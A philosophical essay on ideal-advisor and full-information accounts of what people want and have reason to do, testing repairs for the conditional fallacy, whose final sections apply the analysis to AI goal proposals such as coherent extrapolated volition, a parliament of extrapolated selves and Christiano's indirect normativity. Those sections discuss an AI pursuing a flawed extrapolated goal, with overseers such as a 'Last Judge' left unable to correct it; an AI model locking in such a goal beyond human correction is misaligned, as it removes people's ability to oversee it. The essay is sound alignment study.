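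If relief is worth 8, a complete cure 10 and death −1,000, then picking one of the risky drugs has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495. The safe drug is worth 8, if we treat relief as certain. But a fully informed Jill knows which drug is the cure, and she wants the actual Jill to give John that one. She would never put the safe drug first, because it is certain to be second best, like Ana's test. Jill has no chance to find anything out, so the problem isn't confined to people who want information. It can arise whenever playing safe is sensible.

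We can try to get the expected verdict about Ana by limiting the options that Ana+ compares. Ana can reach for X, but she can't reach for it *as* the drug that suits her. So perhaps Ana+ should compare only testing with picking a drug blindly. That isn't enough if Ana+ also knows which drug Ana would pick. If Ana is about to guess correctly, Ana+ will see that picking blindly leads to 10 and will want her to do that. The alternative is to limit what Ana+ knows.

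| Options that Ana+ compares | What Ana+ knows | Best result without the test | Does she want Ana to test, for 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X, take Y, or test | Which drug suits Ana | 10 | No |
| Take X, take Y, or test | Only what Ana knows | 5 | Yes |
| Pick blindly, or test | Which drug suits Ana, but not which she would pick | 5 | Yes |
| Pick blindly, or test | Which drug suits Ana and which she would pick | 10 or 0 | Only if Ana would pick Y |

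The repair in the second row is the simplest, but it doesn't work in every case. An advisor who knew only what Williams's man knows would let him drink the petrol. To correct him and still send Ana for her test, A+ has to know what is in his glass but not which drug suits Ana. The idea of an ideal advisor doesn't explain why A+ should know the first and not the second.

A defender may again reply that Ana+ has made no mistake, because she tracks what is objectively best for Ana, and that some other theory has to explain what is sensible on Ana's evidence. This reply relies on a distinction between objective reasons, which depend on the facts, and subjective reasons, which depend on a person's beliefs and evidence. Wodak (2017) calls this distinction quite intuitive in *Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?* The position is coherent and natural for a theory of well-being, since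 drug X would in fact do Ana the most good.

This is harder to accept in a theory of what people ought to do. Kiesewetter argues that the "ought" we use in making decisions must be able to guide us. Jill knows that the safe drug is not the objectively best one. If she thinks she ought to do what is objectively best, and intends to do what she thinks she ought, she can't give John the safe drug and has to gamble with his life. Objectivists such as G. E. Moore distinguish what a person ought to do from what we should blame her for, so they can agree that Jill would be to blame for gambling. Kiesewetter answers that this distinction doesn't explain how Jill could be guided towards the safe drug.

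Kiesewetter accepts that a well-informed friend should tell Jill which drug is the cure. On his view, what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she acts. A friend who can reach her speaks truly in telling her to give the cure, because she will have that information by the time she acts. If the friend can't reach her, Jill ought to give the safe drug. Ana+ is imaginary, so she can never reach Ana. "Take X" would be excellent advice if Ana could hear it, but she can't, so on Kiesewetter's view Ana ought to take the test.

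The defence also gives up part of what the advice model was for. Railton wanted to allow for the fact that A might need more information even though A+ doesn't. An A+ who tracks what is best will want A to find something out if knowing it is good for A in itself, or if A couldn't get the best result in any other way. She won't want A to find it out just to choose well, because she can already see which choice is best.

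The objective reading is also awkward as an account of what Ana wants. She wants the drug that suits her, which is X. But she also wants the test, and that want doesn't rest on a false belief or bad reasoning, so there seems to be no good sense in which she doesn't really want it.

### Whether a perfect advisor could deliberate

So far A+ has been able to make up her mind, even if she does so in ways that are no use to A. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that a perfectly rational and omniscient A+ is impossible, because she could never deliberate. The basic argument has three premises:

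1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she can't deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible action.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether she will do it.

It follows that nobody could be both perfectly rational and omniscient.

The first premise is too strong, and Baker weakens it twice. Someone who has decided to mow the lawn knows from her deliberation that she will mow it, so the premise should cover only knowledge from other sources, such as brain scans, psychological laws or an infallible oracle. Someone who knows from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline can still sensibly think about finishing it, since this time might be different, so the premise should also cover only certainty. The argument still works after both changes, because an omniscient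 agent would be certain of all her future actions from sources other than deliberation.

A critic can still object that being certain I will do something doesn't mean that I have to do it. Baker replies with a short proof. Let *p* be the statement that the agent performs some intentional action, and let □ mean "whatever she now does". Slightly simplified, the proof runs as follows:

- *p* → she believes *p*, because she is omniscient.
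- She believes *p* → □(she believes *p*), because she can't give up a certainty at will.
- □(she believes *p* → she doesn't decide on an alternative), because a rational agent can't decide against what she is certain she will do.
- So *p* → □(she doesn't decide on an alternative).
- So *p* → □*p*, because an alternative she can't decide on is not in her power.

The omniscient agent has nothing left to decide because, unlike an ordinary person, she can't change her mind and then revise her expectation of what she will do.

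On the advice model, A+ only has to form a wish about A, not decide what to do herself, so perhaps she could know everything about A's future while being ignorant of her own. Baker answers that A+ is A, idealized. If she knows everything about A, she knows what A would do if A became ideal, and that is what she herself would do. Against the suggestion that she could be ignorant of just that fact, Baker imagines that A can defeat an army of torturing demons only by drinking a potion that makes her ideal. He says that if A+ doesn't know whether an idealized A would fight the demons or join them, she will have no preference about whether A should drink it, and so there will be no fact about what A should do.

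That last step doesn't follow, because people can have preferences while uncertain. Ana prefers testing to guessing even though she doesn't know which drug suits her. Similarly, an A+ who was unsure what an idealized A would do could still think the potion worth the risk, given how bad the demons are. But her advice would then depend on a guess, which making A+ omniscient was meant to rule out.

Baker accepts that we could settle for an almost perfect A+, but there are several candidates. One doesn't know what she will do, another can't control her motives by reflecting on them, and a third manages to deliberate only by disregarding something she is certain of. They may give conflicting advice, and Baker knows of no principled way to choose among them. Even the first, who may look the least irrational, must either be ignorant of much more than her own choices or fail to draw conclusions that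 she can see follow from what she knows, because her future actions follow from the laws of nature and the state of her brain.

Baker aims the argument at theories like Smith's, which explain *all* practical reasons by what an ideal agent would do or advise. He takes no position on theories with a narrower subject, such as Railton's account of a person's good. Those theories might be able to use an independent idea of a reason to explain why A+ should set some of her knowledge aside. He also allows that an A+ like Brandt's might escape the argument, since her wants only have to survive full information and she needn't deliberate about them. But the information would then merely cause her wants to change, and Baker notes the worry that such a change is not in any obvious sense a *rational* improvement. Shemmer's A+ changed in this way when his new experiences left him with a feeling of disgust.

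## Repairs that change the conditional or weaken the idealization

Suikkanen distinguishes two kinds of repair for the conditional fallacy. Universal repairs rewrite the conditional so that no definition built on it goes wrong, while local repairs deal with one subject at a time. The advice model is a local repair. It doesn't work for colours, for example, because a chameleon that changes colour when people look at it has no fully rational counterpart to advise it. The model also has trouble with its own subject, since Ana's idealized self knows which drug suits her and doesn't want her to take the test that would let her find out.

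A good test case for other repairs is a person, A, who has a reason to look something up at the library. Her idealized self, A+, already knows the answer and has no wish to go.

### Restricting the definition to ideal conditions

On the usual kind of definition, X is F now if and only if it would be G in some other circumstances, C. Crispin Wright instead proposed what he called provisional equations, on which X would be F if and only if it was G, provided that C obtained. These equations relate F and G in the same circumstances, so it doesn't matter whether putting X in C changes it. When people watch the shy chameleon, it is red and looks red, as the equation requires, but the equation implies nothing about its colour when nobody is watching.

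An equation for reasons would be: if A were fully informed and rational, she would have a reason to do something if and only if she would be motivated to do it. The library case is not a counterexample, because a fully informed A has no reason to look anything up and no motivation to do so. But the equation doesn't settle whether A has a reason to go to the library as she is now, which is what we wanted to know. This gap is less of a problem for colour, because people see most things in good light sooner or later. Nobody has ever been fully informed, so the equation for reasons never applies to anyone.

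We could add that A's actual reasons are the ones she would have in ideal conditions, except where becoming ideal would change them. But to apply the exception, we would already have to know her actual reasons, which the equation was supposed to identify.

A definition can also work for non-ideal people but fail for ideal ones. Southwood considered defining wrongness by the rules that ideally rational people would agree to live by if they were in our circumstances. Suikkanen objects that this gives the wrong rules for the ideal people. Suppose that ending extreme poverty costs 1,000 and there are 100 affluent people. If everyone gives, each owes 10. In our circumstances, where few people give, the ideal people might settle on 2 each because so little is customary, or on 50 each because so much remains to be done. In their own world, where everyone complies, the first rule would raise 200,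 which is too little, and the second would raise 5,000, which is far more than needed.

Wright's equations can fail even in ideal conditions because, as Eline Gundersen pointed out, they allow for changes caused by the conditions but not for changes caused by the response. A fully informed man might be so self-conscious that noticing his own wish for something spoils it for him. A walk would do him good if a friend dragged him out, but not if he wanted to go, so an equation that links what is good for him with what he wants is false of him.

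Gundersen nevertheless defends definitions of this general kind. In *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* (2013) she considers Wright's equations and proposals by Mark Johnston and Simon Blackburn, then develops her own strategy of relativizing the favourable conditions in such definitions. Daylight, for instance, is good for judging the colour of most things but not of unexposed photographic paper, which it darkens.

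One could apply this idea to wants by letting A+'s knowledge vary with the want being assessed. If the question is whether A really wants to learn something, A+ knows everything except that thing. She knows where the library is, how long the trip takes and why the answer matters, so she wants to go. Ana+ knows the price of the test and how reliable it is, but not which drug suits Ana, so she wants the test.

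This is a good repair for wants to learn things. But it doesn't help Jill, the doctor who should give her patient the safe drug because she can't tell the cure from the fatal one. Jill has no way to find out which is which, so the rule "everything except what she wants to learn" doesn't settle what her idealized self should know. If we withhold nothing, Jill+ will know which drug is the cure and reject the safe one. We could withhold that fact, but this takes a different rule, which must also explain why the man with the petrol should know what is in his bottle.

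### Keeping the basis of a disposition

David Lewis faced the same problem with dispositions, which are tendencies such as fragility. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) calls a disposition finkish if it would disappear as soon as it was tested. C. B. Martin had described a device that makes a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it, and Lewis remarks that a fast enough circuit breaker would do this. In Lewis's own example, a sorcerer takes the place of the guardian spirit and stands ready to cast a spell that removes his favourite glass's fragility if anything strikes it. Until then he does nothing to it. The glass is exactly like the others from the same production line, which are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too.

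Lewis's solution is to keep whatever makes the glass fragile. Slightly simplified, and with s for a stimulus and r for a response, his definition is:

*An object x is disposed to respond to s with r if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and x's having B would together cause r.*

An intrinsic property of x depends only on what x itself is like. Lewis also requires B to include everything about x that helps cause the response. Otherwise a glass with half the properties it needs to be fragile would count as fragile if striking it would supply the other half.

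Lewis's definition works because two conditionals can be true together. If the sorcerer's glass were struck, it would lose B, but if it were struck and kept B, it would break. The second situation is more far-fetched than the first, but we can still ask what would happen in it.

A similar definition of wants would be that A really wants something if and only if she has some psychological feature B such that, if she became fully informed and kept B, the information and B would together cause her to want it. In the library example, A wants to look something up because she cares about the answer and doesn't know it. If B includes her ignorance, she would have to be fully informed and still not know the answer, which is contradictory. If B includes only her caring about the answer, she can keep B when fully informed, but she won't want to look up something she already knows.

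The definition also has trouble with wants that information could both create and destroy. Suppose A would love pineapple if he knew what it tasted like, but he tires of any food after a thousand helpings, and he would eat that much pineapple while becoming fully informed. His palate is a basis for wanting pineapple, and his tendency to tire of food is a basis for not wanting it. Lewis accepts that a glass can be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, if it contains the bases of both dispositions. That is harmless for glasses, but a definition of what A really wants must determine whether he wants pineapple.

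Holding everything about A fixed doesn't help. Lewis considers the suggestion that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck with its whole intrinsic character unchanged. But a glass that didn't change at all wouldn't bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break. Similarly, if the man with the petrol became informed without any change in his psychology, he would still believe the bottle contained gin. The information has to change something, and whoever gives the definition has to decide what it may change, as Tubert does when she exempts unmotivated desires.

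Lewis's definition has also met counterexamples in its original field, the study of dispositions. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, discusses two kinds, raised by Bird and Choi, and assesses ways to defend Lewis against them. A disposition is *masked* if its basis remains but something else prevents the response, as an antidote stops a poison from killing. It is *mimicked* if something else produces the response. Lewis imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who tears apart any foam dish he hears being struck, so the dish breaks, but not in the way that fragile things do.

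Masking is a realistic danger for idealized selves. Full information might leave A's love of music intact but include so much terrible news that she no longer feels like listening to music. Requiring that she keep the basis of her want makes no difference here, because she never lost it.

### Changing the logic

Perhaps the trouble lies in the logic of "if it were so, it would be so". Write □→ for this connection, and let *p* be "A has a reason to look something up", *q* "A is fully informed" and *r* "A is motivated to look something up". Girard and Moretti, in *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, set out the general form of the argument that leads from such a definition to a false conclusion:

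- Necessarily, *p* if and only if (*q* □→ *r*).
- *q* □→ ¬*p*, since a fully informed A would have no reason to look anything up.
- Therefore ¬*p*.

Suppose that *p* is true. By the definition, A would then be motivated if she were fully informed. In the situation where she is fully informed, she is motivated, so it is also true there that she would be motivated if she were fully informed. The definition holds in every possible situation, so it implies that she has a reason there too. But the second premise implies that she doesn't, so *p* must be false.

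The argument works for any response *r*, including "approves" or "would be glad" in place of "is motivated". So if idealization removes what a definition of this form is meant to define, choosing a different response won't save the definition. The advice model avoids the argument because A+'s wish is about A as she actually is. If A were fully informed, her ideal self could want something different for her, because the wish would then be about a better-informed A.

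Inferring "she would be motivated if she were informed" from "she is informed and motivated" relies on strong centering, the assumption that every situation is more similar to itself than any other situation is. Dever, Bonevac and Sosa (2006), in *The conditional fallacy*, suggest that logical rules associated with this assumption help to generate the counterexamples. They see finkish cases as a reason to look for a new conditional that lacks some of the usual assumptions, rather than to give up on conditional definitions. They call it a neighbourhood conditional.

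The same three philosophers later complained that critics of conditional definitions exaggerate what counterexamples prove. Edmund Gettier's cases show that knowledge is not just justified true belief, but they don't rule out defining knowledge by some other list of conditions. This is a fair warning against giving up on every definition because one has failed.

But a new conditional wouldn't help in the library case. Nobody can know an answer and still be moved to find it out, so *r* is false in every situation where *q* is true. So even without strong centering, the definition implies that A has no reason to look anything up.

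Girard and Moretti defend a different kind of conditional definition, on which a statement is true if people would rationally believe it in suitable conditions for inquiry. In one version, conditions are suitable when inquiry is complete. If inquiry were complete, people would rationally believe that it was, so the definition seems to imply that inquiry is already complete. Girard and Moretti reply that this argument is valid only on controversial metaphysical assumptions, which a defender of the definition can reject. Their reply doesn't apply to A's reason to look something up, because they set aside the form of argument above.

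We can easily find a conditional that fits any given fact if we may choose how to measure the similarity of situations. Charles Cross's *Every Proposition is a Counterfactual* proves this for any statement that is true in at least one possible situation and false in at least two. His example is the statement that Harvard has fewer than 20,000 students. On a suitable measure, this is equivalent to the statement that if Harvard had exactly 100 employees who weren't students, its students and those employees would total fewer than 20,100.

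Suppose Harvard has 6,000 students but will enrol 100,000 more if the number of such employees falls below 125. On the usual way of judging similarity, the conditional is false even though Harvard has only 6,000 students. On Cross's measure it is still true, because the closest situation with exactly 100 employees is one in which Harvard has no such policy.

There must likewise be some conditional, on some measure of similarity, that is true exactly when A really wants to go to the library. But we could find it only if we already knew what she really wants. Philosophers hoped for definitions that would let us work out what she wants from ordinary judgments about what would happen to her.

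### Knowing only what is relevant

A more modest repair is to give A+ only the relevant information, which is all that Robertson thinks Williams requires. This is enough for the library case, since a person who knows what she will lose through her ignorance can be motivated to go. According to Robertson, Mark van Roojen gave several similar examples in a 2000 paper subtitled "A Somewhat Less Idealized Account". These examples count against the simple definition, which requires full information, but not against a less demanding one.

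But which facts are relevant depends on the action that A is considering. Suppose drug X is the one that suits Ana. As before, the right drug is worth 10 to her and the test costs 1.

| Action | A relevant fact | What Ana can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Take X without testing | X is the right drug | 10 |
| Take the test, then choose | Ana doesn't know which drug is right | 9, compared with 5 for guessing |

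Each fact would move Ana towards the action beside it, so she can have a reason to take X and a reason to take the test, which seems right. But whether she should take the test depends on whether we use information about X that she lacks. If we do, we compare 10 with 9, and she shouldn't. If we don't, we compare 9 with 5, and she should. An account of what is relevant to each action separately doesn't settle which facts to use when comparing the two actions.

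This is an objection to using Williams's and Robertson's standard to define what Ana wants most, all things considered, not to their own discussions of what it takes to have *a* reason. But even a definition of when A has a reason must still account for Emma's case, since her pill would harm any version of her who could reason soundly. Giving A+ less information reduces the number of counterexamples but doesn't remove them all.

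### A conversation instead of an ideal state

Kate Manne's account uses a conversation with an ideal advisor in place of the ideal state. To handle the case of the man with the petrol, she allows the conversation to be short, so that he learns only that the liquid isn't what he thinks. Hyun therefore takes her considered view to be that A has a reason to do something only if *some* conversation with an ideal advisor, perhaps a very short one, would leave A motivated to do it.

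The short conversation corrects the man's error without filling a gap in his knowledge. Ana and Jill have no false beliefs about the drugs, so an advisor who only corrected errors would have nothing to tell them. Ana would still want the test, and Jill would still prefer the safe drug. This advisor therefore gives the right answer in all three cases, which the fully informed advisor could not do. We also have a reason to treat the cases differently, because the man is wrong about what is in front of him, while Ana and Jill are aware of what they don't know.

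But Manne's advisor can do more than correct errors. The advisor has all the relevant information and could also tell Ana, in a longer conversation, that X is the right drug. Since Manne counts any suitable conversation, her condition allows Ana to have both a reason to test and a reason to take X. As with Robertson's standard, we still need a way to compare the two reasons.

A definition that used only error-correcting conversations would avoid this, but it would not do everything philosophers wanted idealization to do. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no false beliefs about it, so the advisor has no error to correct and the person still doesn't want pineapple. That seems fine if we are asking what the person wants, but less satisfactory if we are asking what would be good for them.

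Errors can also be hard to separate from ignorance. Suppose Ana has misleading evidence that makes it 95 per cent likely that Y is the right drug, but the right drug is X. If she believes outright that Y is right, the advisor can correct that false belief. If she only thinks Y is very likely to be right, she has judged the evidence correctly and believes nothing false, but she will skip the test and probably take Y.

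Hyun's counterexamples raise a different problem, because even the shortest conversation with the advisor would end Ms. Introvert's loneliness and make Mrs. Prideful depressed.

Lewis's method could help Manne. We can ask what Ms. Introvert would want if she talked to the advisor but stayed as lonely and as rested as before. That would be strange, but it isn't contradictory in the way being both fully informed and ignorant is. In that case, she would want to call her friend. Likewise, if Mrs. Prideful kept her ordinary concerns during the conversation, she would want to eat.

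The cost is that Manne's account would no longer be about what reasoning with these women would actually do to them. That matters because she wants to explain the concept of a reason through the practice of reasoning with people. In Hyun's reconstruction, her argument has two premises:

1. A reason for A to do something is a consideration that her ideal advisor could aptly cite in favour of doing it while reasoning with her.
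2. The advisor could aptly cite such a consideration only if A would end up at least somewhat motivated.

It follows that A has a reason to do something only if the conversation would leave her at least somewhat motivated to do it. Hyun rejects the first premise. Ms. Introvert's loneliness is a reason for her to call her friend, but she isn't lonely once the advisor is talking to her, so the advisor can't aptly tell her, "You should call, because you're lonely."

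A defender could let the advisor cite how things were before the conversation began. Ms. Introvert *was* lonely, and that was a reason to call. This would rescue a version of the first premise but not the second, because learning that she had a reason to call an hour ago wouldn't make her want to call now.

Hyun draws a further conclusion that his cases don't support. Manne admits that, on her view, a callous husband who beats his wife may have no reason to change, and she calls her view sad because of this. Hyun says that because her view is false, we can go on believing that the husband has every reason to treat his wife more kindly. But the cases of Ms. Introvert and Mrs. Prideful show only that a conversation can temporarily change what a person cares about. Both had the relevant motive beforehand. If the husband never cared about his wife, a version of internalism that handled these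 cases correctly could still imply that he has no reason to change.

### Using the wants people already have

All these repairs keep some idealization, so they all face Enoch's question. If a person's wants are what make things good for her, why not use the wants she has? The repairs make this question harder to answer. Sobel's answer was that A+ needs an accurate view of what the options are like. That is a good reason to give A+ information, but not to withhold the result of Ana's test or to keep Ms. Introvert lonely while she talks. If we do these things only because the definition would otherwise give the wrong answer, we are relying on an independent view of what Ana and Ms. Introvert want, and adjusting the idealized self to match.

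The simplest alternative is to say that A really wants whatever she actually wants. This contains no conditional, so it can't commit the conditional fallacy. It also handles the desire for information correctly, since it implies that the person on her way to the library really wants to look something up and that Ana really wants the test. But it implies that the man with the petrol really wants to drink what is in his bottle, a kind of mistake that idealization was meant to remove.

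Hubin handles this mistake by giving authority only to what a person wants for its own sake. The man wants a gin and tonic, and drinking petrol wouldn't get him one. The fact that the bottle contains petrol is enough to show this, without appeal to an ideal self.

Yet the problem in Ana's case arises even without an ideal self. She wants to recover with as little burden as possible, as an end. Given the facts, taking X at once would serve this end better than taking the test, but given her evidence, the test would serve it better than guessing. If we judge means by the facts, then, we get the wrong answer about the test, but if we judge them by the person's evidence, the man has every reason to drink from the bottle. So part of what looked like a fault in idealized selves comes from the more general question of whether to judge a person's choices by the facts or by what she has reason to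 believe.

Appealing to a person's actual wants has a further problem when the person is mistaken about an end. The woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart may want this for its own sake, in which case no fact about means will correct her. Hubin answers that her disappointment would show she never had an underlying want for the marriage. That is sometimes plausible, but people do want things for their own sake and then find they were wrong about what having them would be like.

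Another way to avoid idealizing people as fully informed or perfectly rational is to judge each possible life by the wants the person would have while living it. If the woman married, she would soon stop wanting to be married to this man, so the marriage wouldn't give her what she wanted by then. Someone who tried pineapple would want more of it. This approach gets both cases right as a view about what is good for people.

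But it brings back a version of the problem that troubled Sidgwick, because living a life can change someone's wants as thoroughly as learning about it can. Sidgwick's contented pig has everything he wants because his way of living has changed what he wants. If we judge that life by the wants he has while living it, we have to call it a success, even if it would have horrified him beforehand.

The approach is even less suitable for defining what a person wants now. A man who hates the thought of heroin might want little else once he was addicted, but that doesn't show that he really wants heroin today. His present dread of addiction is a better guide to what he wants, and it doesn't depend on his knowing everything about the drug.

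## Coherent extrapolated volition and other AI goals defined by idealized people

An obvious goal to give a very powerful AI system is to help people get what they want. But a system that simply followed requests would pour petrol for the man who believes it is gin. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a system should instead act on what humankind would want if people knew more and thought better. He calls what someone would want after these improvements their extrapolated volition. Humankind's volition is coherent to the extent that different people's extrapolated wants agree.

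### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses the first box and asks for it, but the diamond is in the second. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants the second box.

He gives four explanations of why handing over the first box wouldn't help Fred. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen the other box. Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and he asked for the first one only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen the second box.

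These explanations give the same answer about Fred but belong to different theories. The second relies on later regret, which Sidgwick thought a poor test because some choices change the person who would do the regretting. The third uses only what Fred already wants, as Hubin does, so it can't commit the conditional fallacy. The fourth is a small-scale full-information account.

Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a friendly AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of them. Yet today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. For example, he wouldn't want an AI to fill the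 solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

In his full formula, Yudkowsky asks what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The third condition goes beyond anything in Sidgwick or Brandt. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The improvement comes from an ideal Fred already has, much as Beaulieu suggested when he counted a person's ideals among her motives.

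A further clause says that a person's volition should include only the desires the person would want included. In Shemmer's case, becoming informed leaves A+ with a disgust that A never felt. The clause solves this problem if A, or a slightly improved A, decides what to include, but not if the disgusted A+ does. Yudkowsky saw that the order matters, and wrote that an extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", with each improved self choosing the standard for the next. But a disgust that enters at an early step can still influence every later one.

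### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and called them ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the present person. At a short distance she would readily agree once it was explained, at a medium distance she would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the want incomprehensible.

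The muddled want resembles Lewis's finkish dispositions, because getting the banana makes the person stop wanting it. Yudkowsky's practical answer is that an AI should give a muddled want less weight.

Distance limits the influence of selves who have changed beyond recognition. Yudkowsky imagined an 80 per cent probability that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we could understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He generally wanted an AI to require much more certainty and agreement before pursuing a specific outcome than before heeding a warning. He set a stricter limit for people, saying that a helpful friend shouldn't go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, because our predictions are unreliable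 and we are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good.

But none of the three measures detects the conditional fallacy. In the library example, the person wants to go and look something up, but their informed self doesn't want to go because it already knows the answer. This lack of interest is predictable and consistent, so it has no spread or muddle. Distance measures how strange an extrapolated want would seem to the actual person, and here it is very short, since anyone can understand why someone who knows the answer wouldn't go. But a want can be easy to understand and still depend on a fact that is true only of the informed self.

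### Copying the extrapolated person or acting on their advice

The box example fits both of Smith's models. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would choose the second box for himself, and he would also want a helper to give it to the ignorant Fred. Some of Yudkowsky's wording suggests the example model, as when he describes the ideal as inserting new knowledge into your mind, having you think for a year, or seeing what your opinion would be after fifty years of growing up.

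However, most of the essay points towards the advice model. Yudkowsky wanted to be able to give an AI the instruction "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run", which is about what someone should do for people as they are now. The distant future selves he describes warn us that we will regret something, rather than just setting an example. The cheesecake passage also counts against copying, though the reason Yudkowsky gives there is distance, not the difference between two people's situations. He also denied that extrapolated volition has any moral authority, so he would not have to change his mind if he disagreed with humankind's.

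Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later and clearer statement of the proposal, in which the AI should do roughly what existing people would "want*" it to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and knew themselves perfectly. The asterisk marks an extrapolated want. Since this want is about the AI's actions, the proposal is best read as an advice model in which the AI carries out the advice.

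Suppose Alma, the furious squash player, has just lost, and an AI assistant can either book the table where the players usually sit together after a match or call her a taxi. Alma+ would like to sit down with the winner, so an AI that copied Alma+'s wants would book the table, and Alma would probably hit someone. An AI that did what Alma+ would want it to do for Alma would call the taxi.

Copying what idealized people would want for themselves would be worse for a whole population than for one person. People who knew everything the AI knew would have no use for schools, libraries or second medical opinions. An AI that arranged the world to suit them would have no reason to keep these available, even though everyone alive would still need them.

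Arbital's wording doesn't fully exclude this result. "What people would want the AI to do if they knew everything" could refer to an AI that serves those all-knowing people or one that serves us. The designers have to specify that the AI will act in the actual world, among people with their actual ignorance and tempers. They also face Smith and Tubert's question of which features of actual people the extrapolated selves should treat as fixed.

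### A parliament of extrapolated selves

In 2013 Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether the objections to ideal advisor theories also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. They introduced those theories with a version of the library case in which someone needs to look up a film's showing times. They argued that extrapolating humankind's volition might require at least partly extrapolating each individual's, and that the result for one person looks much like an ideal advisor.

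They offered a model inspired by Nick Bostrom's parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament. The members would vote on what to do and could trade votes.

The parliament answers three of Sobel's four objections. It gives a way to combine the conflicting advice of this year's A+ and next year's. It also avoids both objections to amnesia, because no member has to live one life, forget it and live another. Muehlhauser and Williamson conceded that the fourth objection, that A+ may look down on A's life and want A dead, still applies. They also conceded that no member could compare all of A's possible lives, that a random selection might produce a parliament of the mad, and that detailed simulations might be beings with moral claims of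 their own.

A parliament helps with errors that differ between members, but not with errors they share. Suppose A's life is worth 60 and five members rate it at 80, 50, 50, 65 and 55. Their average is 60, which is correct. If each member also deducts 100 because A's life seems limited compared with their own, the average falls to −40, and adding more members who make the same deduction doesn't correct it.

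One could reply that the deduction comes from judging a life by how much has been lost, and that people's judgments of gains and losses are inconsistent. An AI would have to remove these inconsistencies before it could extract any stable set of wants from a person, and the contempt might disappear with them. But the conditional fallacy doesn't depend on inconsistent judgments. A thousand informed versions of Ana would all know which drug suits her, so none would want to take the test for herself.

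### A way of finding out, or a definition

Muehlhauser and Williamson's more general reply was that the two projects have different aims. An ideal advisor theory defines what is good for a person, so a single clear counterexample refutes it. Extrapolated volition is a technique an AI could use to find out what is good for a person, and it only has to be accurate enough to lead to a world worth living in. The AI would use A+ as evidence, as the friend choosing a gift does.

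This answer works well for rare cases. Nobody would need to worry if an AI's goal went wrong only for people like Emma, whose pill harms anyone who can reason soundly. The answer works less well for Ana's case, because inquiry is so common and a method that predictably omits the value of finding things out is also unreliable as evidence. But designers who know about this bias can correct for it, as Railton's chemist corrects for a thermometer that warms the sample. They can ask the extrapolated person about the actual person's situation instead of her own.

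The reply also assumes that there is an independent fact to find out. Arbital links the proposal to a metaethical theory on which to ask what is right, so far as the question means anything, is to ask what an idealized version of oneself would want*. Someone who accepts that theory is using A+ as a definition, so they can't defend the AI proposal by saying that A+ is only evidence.

In the practical version of this problem, an AI is already pursuing the result of the extrapolation, so an error in the method becomes part of its goal unless something outside the method can catch it. To allow for such errors, Yudkowsky meant extrapolated volition to be only a starting point, which could replace itself with whatever people turned out to want. He thought a young AI should shut down or call a programmer rather than guess if the results were too chaotic. He also considered a "Last Judge", one person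 who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

But the judge hasn't been idealized, and any good future may contain something that shocks people today. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such a system, look at the result and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in combat. If they reject it, they lose the correction they built the system to get. If they don't look, and the method has failed, they may end up with a world of paperclips.

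### Christiano's simulated person

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to state a goal of this kind precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a process for identifying the right values instead of a list of values. Christiano didn't consider his goal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

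The definition begins with the simplest mathematical model of an actual person that fits a record of how the person responds to various inputs. It places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with a very powerful computer and as much time as she needs. She can study, run experiments, or create copies of herself to work with. Eventually she writes down a definition of utility, a score that the real AI will try to maximize. The AI can reason about what she would probably write without anyone running the simulation, just as we can predict that a careful person wouldn't ask for a universe of paperclips.

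This improves on a vague appeal to what someone would want, and it follows the advice model, because the simulated person has to give a goal for an AI that she knows will act in a world unlike her own. If she were asked what she wanted for herself, she might name things she lacks in the simulation, such as company or a window.

Her situation could still influence what she writes. After centuries without a deadline, she may underrate the cost of delay. Suppose a good decision today is worth 8 to people in the actual world, and a perfect decision in a hundred years is worth 10 to whoever is still alive. Because she has waited far longer than that for her own answers, she may prefer the perfect decision, even though most people alive today would die before it came. She could also grow used to solitude, or come to care most about the problems that fill her days. She can correct for these effects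 if she notices them, but her surroundings have also shaped the judgment she would use to do so. The only friends who could point out that she has changed are simulated ones who have been through the same thing.

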